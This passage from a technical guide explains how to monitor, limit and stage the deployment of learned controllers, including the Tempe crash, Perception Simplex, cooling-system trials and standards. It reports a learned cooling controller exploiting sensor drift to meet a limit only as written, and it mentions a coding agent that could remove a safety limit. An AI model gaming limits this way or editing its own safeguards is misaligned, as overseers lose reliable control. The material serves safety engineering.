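A limit can also prevent every collision and still keep the machine from reaching its destination. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn that barrier functions can make a machine circle endlessly, drift away without bound or stop in the wrong place. For example, the cart's planner might keep steering at a pillar while the barrier function holds the cart still in front of it. A test that counts only collisions would pass such a run, so the test should also require each run to end at the destination or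 with a call for help.

When staff switch a limit off, it stops intervening, and this can be detected. The earlier figures give about 1.6 false stops an hour for the cart. If these are independent, a working limit has only about one chance in 650 of making none in four hours. If a cart goes that long without a stop, it is worth checking the switch.

### The death in Tempe

Engineers sometimes weaken a limit to avoid false alarms. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing with an experimental automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

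The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then the car did not brake at once, because Uber had built in a one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. During that second, the system checked the hazard or the operator could take over. A car at about 40 mph travels 18 m in that time. It was probably too late to avoid the collision completely, but braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed.

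The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it while the experimental system was driving, which left the operator as the last protection. She had been looking at her phone, and the system's audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The Board named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

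A fault-injection test could have revealed much of this beforehand. Engineers could have fed the system data for a crossing pedestrian whose label kept changing, then measured how late it braked with the factory system off and nobody touching the controls.

### Judging a scene without recognising it

A monitor offers little protection against perception errors if it relies on the same perception network as the planner. A tester can check for this dependence by deleting an obstacle from the network's output. If neither the planner nor the monitor responds to the obstacle, they share a common cause of failure.

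This may seem unavoidable on a road, because a monitor needs a neural network to distinguish a child from a cardboard box, and nobody can verify a neural network.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues that a car can avoid an object without recognising it. A route is safe if it stays outside every occupied area, so the monitor only needs to know where those areas are. It needs the distance to each obstacle, within a known error, and the line on the road that the car must not cross. Underestimating the distance makes the car brake too soon, but overestimating it can cause a collision.

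The monitor uses a lidar with vertically stacked lasers and calculates the slope between the points where neighbouring beams land. The slope is 0° between two points on a flat road and 90° between two on an upright obstacle. The code treats a change of more than 10° as an obstacle. If two beams hit the obstacle, the slope goes from 0° to 90° in two changes, so at least one change is 45° or more and the code detects the obstacle.

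From this geometry, Bansal and colleagues calculated how far away the monitor is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height, then used the cart's stopping-distance formula to find a safe speed. For a simulated car braking at 7.5 m/s² and an obstacle 0.75 m tall, the highest safe speed was 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph. That speed implies certain detection at about 21 m, although the lidar's range was 100 m. The calculation allowed 10 ms for computing, but the worst times for the monitor's two parts in their timing tests add up to 48 ms, which would lower the safe speed to about 17.4 m/s.

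The neural network still drives the car. The monitor compares the obstacles it detects with those the network detects, and brakes if the network has missed one that the car might hit.

The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings of real driving. These contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, with each obstacle counted once per frame. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them and flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers checked these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to the code splitting one vehicle into two boxes, which left no real misses. This is encouraging, but the people who built the system made the final judgments, and repeated frames of the same car are not independent tests.

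They also ran 2,400 simulations with different speeds and distances. In some, they removed the obstacle from the network's output. At speeds below the limit, these runs ended the same way as runs in which the car braked from the start, the best possible response. Above the limit, the car collided more often with the injected fault than when it braked from the start.

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, so it would not have covered a person crossing the road. The monitor also stops intervening once the network reports the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. In Tempe, the system had detected an object but responded badly, so this design might not have helped. The lidar's range also falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog, assuming typical values for how much they weaken the beams.

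### Giving the monitor some learned information

Perception Simplex can also brake unnecessarily. It has no lane information, so it may stop for a car parked safely in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces this problem by letting the monitor and the learned driver exchange information.

When the driver proposes an unsafe action, the monitor sends back the constraint the action broke, such as the obstacle's position, and requests another. If the second proposal also fails the check, the monitor brakes. The driver also sends the monitor its estimate of the lane boundaries. The monitor uses this estimate to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, only release the accelerator for those in an adjacent lane, and ignore those farther away.

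Bansal and colleagues prove that this doesn't weaken the protection against missed obstacles, provided that lane detection works and is independent of obstacle detection. The monitor must never use a learned output that obstacle detection depends on, because one error in that output could make both the driver and the monitor miss an obstacle.

The new link adds risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, a case in which neither design guarantees safety. If each fault has a 50% chance of passing along each connection it can take, the chance of a dangerous action is 75% without a monitor, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex.

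The experiments in one simulator used ten runs for each design and situation.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: routes finished |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The car never finished its route with either monitor when the obstacle was in the car's lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a second simulator, whose planner could use the monitor's feedback, the car completed 29 of 39 such runs. The researchers didn't test the two links together.

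The independence condition may not hold in the first simulator, where the driver was a single end-to-end network. Bansal and colleagues state that the network's lane and obstacle outputs are independent, but outputs of one network often share its early layers, and here both use the same sensors. A builder can test this by blurring or darkening the camera images and recording whether the network stops detecting lanes and obstacles at the same time. The experiments couldn't reveal such a link because Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection and working sensors.

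These designs answer the objection for obstacles that have a shape and a position, but not for the refund agent's photos, because no simple measurement shows whether a scratch was there before delivery.

### Agents trained behind a limit

An agent that always trains with a limit in place never crashes during training, and several experiments have tested whether it comes to depend on the limit.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. They tested each agent with the limit on and off. The table gives docking success rates for one training algorithm and one type of limit, averaged over ten agents per row. Some agents lost a small amount of reward whenever the limit intervened.

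| Task and training | Limit on | Limit off |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional docking, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Two-dimensional docking, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Three-dimensional docking, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional docking, penalty | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, success stayed at 100% with the limit off. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on the limit. Agents whose training differed only in the random numbers used behaved differently, so testing one agent is weak evidence about another. A penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

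The size of the penalty matters too. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained simulated drones to follow a figure of eight and penalised them according to how much the limit corrected their commands. The maximum score was 250.

| Training | Score with the limit | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Limit, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
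| Limit, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Limit, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Limit, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Without the limit, drones from every kind of training still broke the safety constraints, though a larger penalty reduced the violations. The score doesn't include these violations because it measures only how well the drones followed the path. With a weight of 10, the drones therefore seem to have become independent of the limit with almost no loss in score. Drones trained without a limit had the opposite problem and flew worse once they had one, as the first row shows.

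Researchers disagree about whether to remove the limit after training. In *CBF-RL* (2025), Yang, Werner and colleagues filtered a humanoid robot's actions and rewarded safe ones during training. To save computation, they then removed the filter, and they report that the robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in service, so that the agent learns to avoid unnecessary interventions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that training with a suitable filter does not reduce long-run performance. The cart should keep its limit, because the drones broke constraints even after training with heavy penalties.

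A planner that depends on the limit can still cause accidents, even if the limit stays in place. Suppose a retrained planner relies on the monitor to brake, so each cart needs stopping once an hour instead of once in 100 hours. If the limit still fails once in 1,000 demands, the 50 carts would have 200 accidents a year instead of two. Engineers should run each new planner in simulation with the limit off and count the collisions, then run it with the limit on and count the interventions.

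## Putting the system into service and widening its limits

A planner that does well in simulation has not yet driven a real cart among staff, so builders hand over control in stages. They start where a mistake would do the least harm and decide in advance what each stage must achieve before the next begins.

### From advice to control

In the advice stage, the learned component suggests what to do and a person decides. In silent running, also known as shadow mode, it makes decisions alongside the existing controller, but they have no effect. It then gets control within narrow limits, which the builder later widens.

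The table shows how the shop could introduce its refund agent. A wrong payment is one that a careful colleague would have refused.

| Stage | What to record | What permits the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: a colleague decides on every proposed refund | The proposal, the decision and the reason for any change | Colleagues accept at least 95% of proposals unchanged | The shop withdraws the agent if checking its proposals takes longer than doing the work |
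| Silent running: the gate checks the agent's tool calls, but no money moves | The agent's decision, the colleague's decision and the gate's answer | At most four wrong payments in 1,000 claims, had the calls run | A kind of mistake that colleagues had not seen before |
| Narrow limits: the agent pays refunds of up to $10 | Payments, refusals, false blocks and corrections by staff | At most four wrong payments in 1,000, and a successful practice return to manual work | Any payment that breaks one of the gate's rules, or four wrong payments in a weekly sample of 100 |
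| Wider limits: up to $25, then up to $50 | The same, with separate figures for the newly permitted amounts | The same test, counting only the newly permitted amounts | The same events, which return the agent to its previous limit |

Four wrong payments in 1,000 give a 95% upper bound of 0.92% on the error rate, so the shop can report a rate below 1%. By the 3/n bound, 300 claims without a mistake would support the same conclusion sooner. But an agent whose true error rate is 0.3% would pass the shorter test only 41% of the time, compared with 82% for the longer one.

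The weekly sample has to catch a bad agent without often sending back a good one. If four or more mistakes in a sample of 100 send an agent back, an agent with a 1% error rate would be sent back about once a year. If its error rate rose to 5%, it would have about a three in four chance of being sent back each week.

The advice stage can make the agent look better than it is, because a busy colleague may approve proposals without reading them. To check for this, the shop can mix in a few proposals it knows are wrong and count how many of them colleagues reject. Silent running avoids this problem by hiding the agent's decision from the colleague. But it tests only the agent's first move, because the customer then replies to what the colleague wrote.

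A person can't approve the cart's 25 plans a second, so the advice stage has to cover decisions made less often, such as the route for a whole trip. The planner can then run silently while an older controller drives. When the planner takes over, the builder can start with a low speed limit. With the 120 ms time-out, the cart needs 0.15 m to stop from 0.5 m/s, 0.43 m from 1 m/s and 1.35 m from 2 m/s. A thousand safe hours at 1 m/s are therefore weak evidence that the cart is safe at 2 m/s, where it needs more than three times the distance to stop.

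Refunds have a similar problem. A $40 refund attracts more dishonest claims than an $8 one, so the count starts again with each new limit. Only some of the shop's 1,000 monthly claims fall in each price range, so a stage may take several months.

### Google's data centres

Google followed part of this sequence when it introduced machine learning to cool its data centres. Google (2016) reported that a system from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At that time the system only made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out.

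*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the move to direct control. Operators had learned from the system's advice, for example to spread the cooling load across more equipment, but following it took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether the system could make the changes itself.

In the 2018 version, the system took a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software discarded actions whose predicted benefit was too uncertain and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen actions against separate limits before carrying them out. If the learned system broke a limit, the plant automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could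 also end AI control at any time and return to the on-site rules.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), Google's head of data centres said that managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about giving the new one more control. Two years of advice can justify some of that trust, but because people vetted every action, those years are weaker evidence about what happens without vetting.

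Google kept the limits narrow at first, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen them as the technology matured. Google reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency still rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute this to more data, as training examples grew from about 12 million to more than 80 million. But they compared the system with past performance, so changes in weather, equipment or workload may explain some of the improvement.

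Recent accounts leave it unclear how much Google's system saves today or how far the company has widened its limits. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the technology as deployed across Google's data centres but repeats the 2016 savings figure. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still refers to that figure nearly a decade later, and warns that savings from AI cooling are not always comparable between sites.

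### The Trane trials

Two later trials provide better evidence of savings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe how they worked with Trane, a supplier of building control systems, to adapt Google's method. One trial was at a university cooling plant that served several buildings, and the other was at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

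For three months at each site, the learned system and Trane's existing rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The researchers left out the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned system saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Engineers had improved the existing rules before the trials, so the savings might have been larger in a typical building. Savings were smaller in hot weather with heavy loads, when the equipment ran close to capacity and the system had fewer choices.

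The system's actions were subject to 59 limits, such as the range of water temperatures it could request. Software enforced these by excluding forbidden actions from the system's choices. Another 24 limits applied to later sensor readings, which also depend on the weather and the building. These were not hard limits, because the software could only predict the readings. It used ten neural networks to do so and left a wider margin where they disagreed. The readings stayed within the limits most of the time, about as often as under the existing rules.

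Hand-written rules determined how many chillers (the machines that cool the water) should run. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

Trane's rules controlled the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the learned system's settings. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned system broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Either side could also end AI control by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to resume it.

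Some of those returns exposed conflicts between the limits. Building managers had never had to write their requirements so exactly, and some combinations of requirements left the system with no permitted action. Silent running can test the limits as well as the model. By comparing the two controllers' decisions, the researchers found other limits that were too strict. Several times, the existing rules took an action that the learned system would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it.

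The trials also exposed a weakness of learning from an existing controller. Trane's rules had kept many settings constant, so an early model learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather, without using the settings. Its predictions were accurate on past data but useless for choosing settings. The researchers then tested whether the model reacted correctly to a change in one setting. For example, they changed a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit and compared the predicted change in energy use with estimates from experts and past data. They also chose the model's inputs more carefully and trained it only on data from the learned system's own periods of control, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data.

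Silent running has the same gap, because it shows the effects of the existing controller's actions but not the effects the new component's actions would have had. A builder can learn those effects only by giving the component some control, which is a good reason to keep the first limits narrow.

Sensors drifted too. In one case, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe. The pipe had an upper limit of 45°F, and the system learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe's reading to 45°F. This saved energy and stayed within the limit as written. But if the pipe's thermometer had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have made the water too warm while the pipe's reading still looked correct.

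### Two drives on Mars

The Perseverance rover is a recent example of the advice stage. A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so engineers cannot steer the rover directly. They send it a route of waypoints, and the rover's navigation software avoids obstacles between them.

NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models planned the waypoints for two drives, one of 210 m on 8 December 2025 and one of 246 m on 10 December. Claude used orbital images and ground-slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars.

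JPL says the route had no input from human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the engineers divided the route there more precisely. The change was small, but sand is a serious hazard to rovers, and Spirit got permanently stuck in it in 2009.

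The two drives show that a language model can produce a route that the rover can complete after only small corrections. Two drives are too few to establish how often such routes would fail, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 78%. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 drives without a failure.

Even 300 successes would not measure Claude's reliability alone, because the simulation, the engineers and the rover's navigation software also contributed. JPL could learn more about the model by keeping every original plan and recording which changes were necessary for safety. Anthropic, which sells the model, reports that the engineers estimate this method will halve planning time. JPL could easily check this by timing the planning and review of later drives.

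### Changing the model or the limits

A system that has reached its widest limits will still change. The provider may retire the model, or the warehouse may replace the cart's tyres. Each log entry should therefore include the versions of the model, its instructions, the control scaffolding and the limits.

When the model changes, the refund agent should go back to silent running while the old model keeps handling claims where possible. To detect changes that the provider doesn't announce, the shop can send the model the same 200 recorded requests every morning and compare the values in its tool calls. A few differences may be random, but a sudden increase is a reason to return to an earlier stage.

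Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, which makes this kind of testing difficult. A decision every five minutes produces only about 300 examples a day. Even if all 300 were free of errors, the 3/n bound on the error rate would be 1%, and the count would restart with the next day's model. They also tested how the model reacted to each setting, and the combined score from these tests became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. A builder who retrains frequently has to rely on such tests and on limits that don't change with the model.

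Builders should avoid changing several things at once. Savings in the Trane trials increased over time, but Luo and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was more data, software fixes or cooler weather.

Changes to the limits need at least as much care as changes to the model. Suppose someone changes the cart's assumed braking from 2 to 2.5 m/s² in a settings file. The monitor now overestimates the braking, as it does on a wet floor. It lets the cart travel at full speed with an obstacle 1.15 m away, and the cart hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s.

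The limits therefore belong under version control, which records every past value, who changed it and why. A second person should approve any change that loosens a limit, after the tests have run again. Ideally, that person is not responsible for how many boxes the carts deliver. The learned component must not be able to edit the file, and a coding agent that helps maintain the software shouldn't be able to either, since the agent could remove a limit while fixing something else.

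Anyone on duty should be able to tighten a limit or switch the learned component off without waiting for approval. Tightening a limit can also cause trouble, as when the Trane system had no permitted action left, so someone should rerun the tests soon afterwards. A new refund limit should apply to every payment not yet sent, including those from jobs that started under the old limit. Otherwise, a claim that waited three days for approval could still be paid under a limit the shop had withdrawn.

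### What an assessor should ask to see

Four published texts help an assessor decide what to ask for. Their questions are useful for both a refund agent and a warehouse cart, although none was written for a refund agent and only some could apply to a warehouse cart.

An assessor can begin with where the protection works. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, covers unmanned aircraft that contain functions nobody has assured in the traditional way. It defines the coverage of a safety system as

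D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF

D_M is the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble, and D_RF is the set in which the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe. The system has coverage only in conditions that belong to both sets, and the designer must ensure that nobody uses it anywhere else. If the cart's scanner works throughout the warehouse but its brakes have been verified only on dry floors, a wet loading bay is outside the coverage. The assessor should ask for a map of the covered area and find out what keeps the cart inside it.

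F3269 also requires the designer to measure delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, prevent harmful jolts when control switches, and detect failures in the protective parts. For the cart, the assessor should see the measurements behind the 120 ms time-out, the 5 ms check and the 50 ms for the brakes to engage. F3269 recommends but does not require keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate and avoiding rapid switching between controllers. A cart could therefore meet every requirement and still stop so often that staff switch the monitor off, so the assessor should also ask for the number of false stops.

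ASTM F3269-21 does not cover the integration of hardware and software, and it advises against using a monitor to make up for a badly designed learned function. ASTM says the current version lets a developer upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal change to the approval. This saves time, but an assessor should still ask how often each new version triggers the protection. The standard remains in force, and the Japanese Standards Association includes it in its contents list for ASTM's 2026 collection.

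The assessor also needs to know whether the protection depends on a learned component. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, distinguishes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The cart's monitor is a conventional safety function. If the monitor used the planner's estimate of where the aisle runs, part of the safety function would be learned. The assessor should therefore ask for a list of every learned output the monitor uses.

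TR 5469 was still current in August 2026. According to the certification company Nemko, it gives guidance but sets no mandatory requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, it will also cover how security threats affect safety. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

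An assessor can turn to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as PAS 8800, for evidence about the learned component. It applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles and covers harmful behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, design errors or random hardware faults. ISO's summary of the draft lists safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, ways to contain failures, and testing. A builder of the cart's planner could use it to explain why the training data includes shiny packaging and poor light. PAS 8800 does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks or cover the development of AI outside the vehicle. It is still available, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026.

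All this evidence then has to support a safety case, which UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, calls for. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument can cover maintenance and outside services as well as the vehicle. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", and expects design teams to add hazards that its lists omit. The third edition was still the latest in June 2026.

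UL 4600 assumes the vehicle operates without human supervision and leaves out how well a human driver watches the system or takes over. It would therefore not have covered the operator's inattention in Tempe. The early stages of introduction depend on this supervision, so for those stages the assessor should ask how many deliberately wrong proposals the staff caught and how long they took to respond.

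The assessor should also ask for the criteria for each stage, proof that they predate the results, and a record of each time the system went back a stage. If it has never gone back after a year of service, the assessor can ask the builder to trigger a return on the spot.
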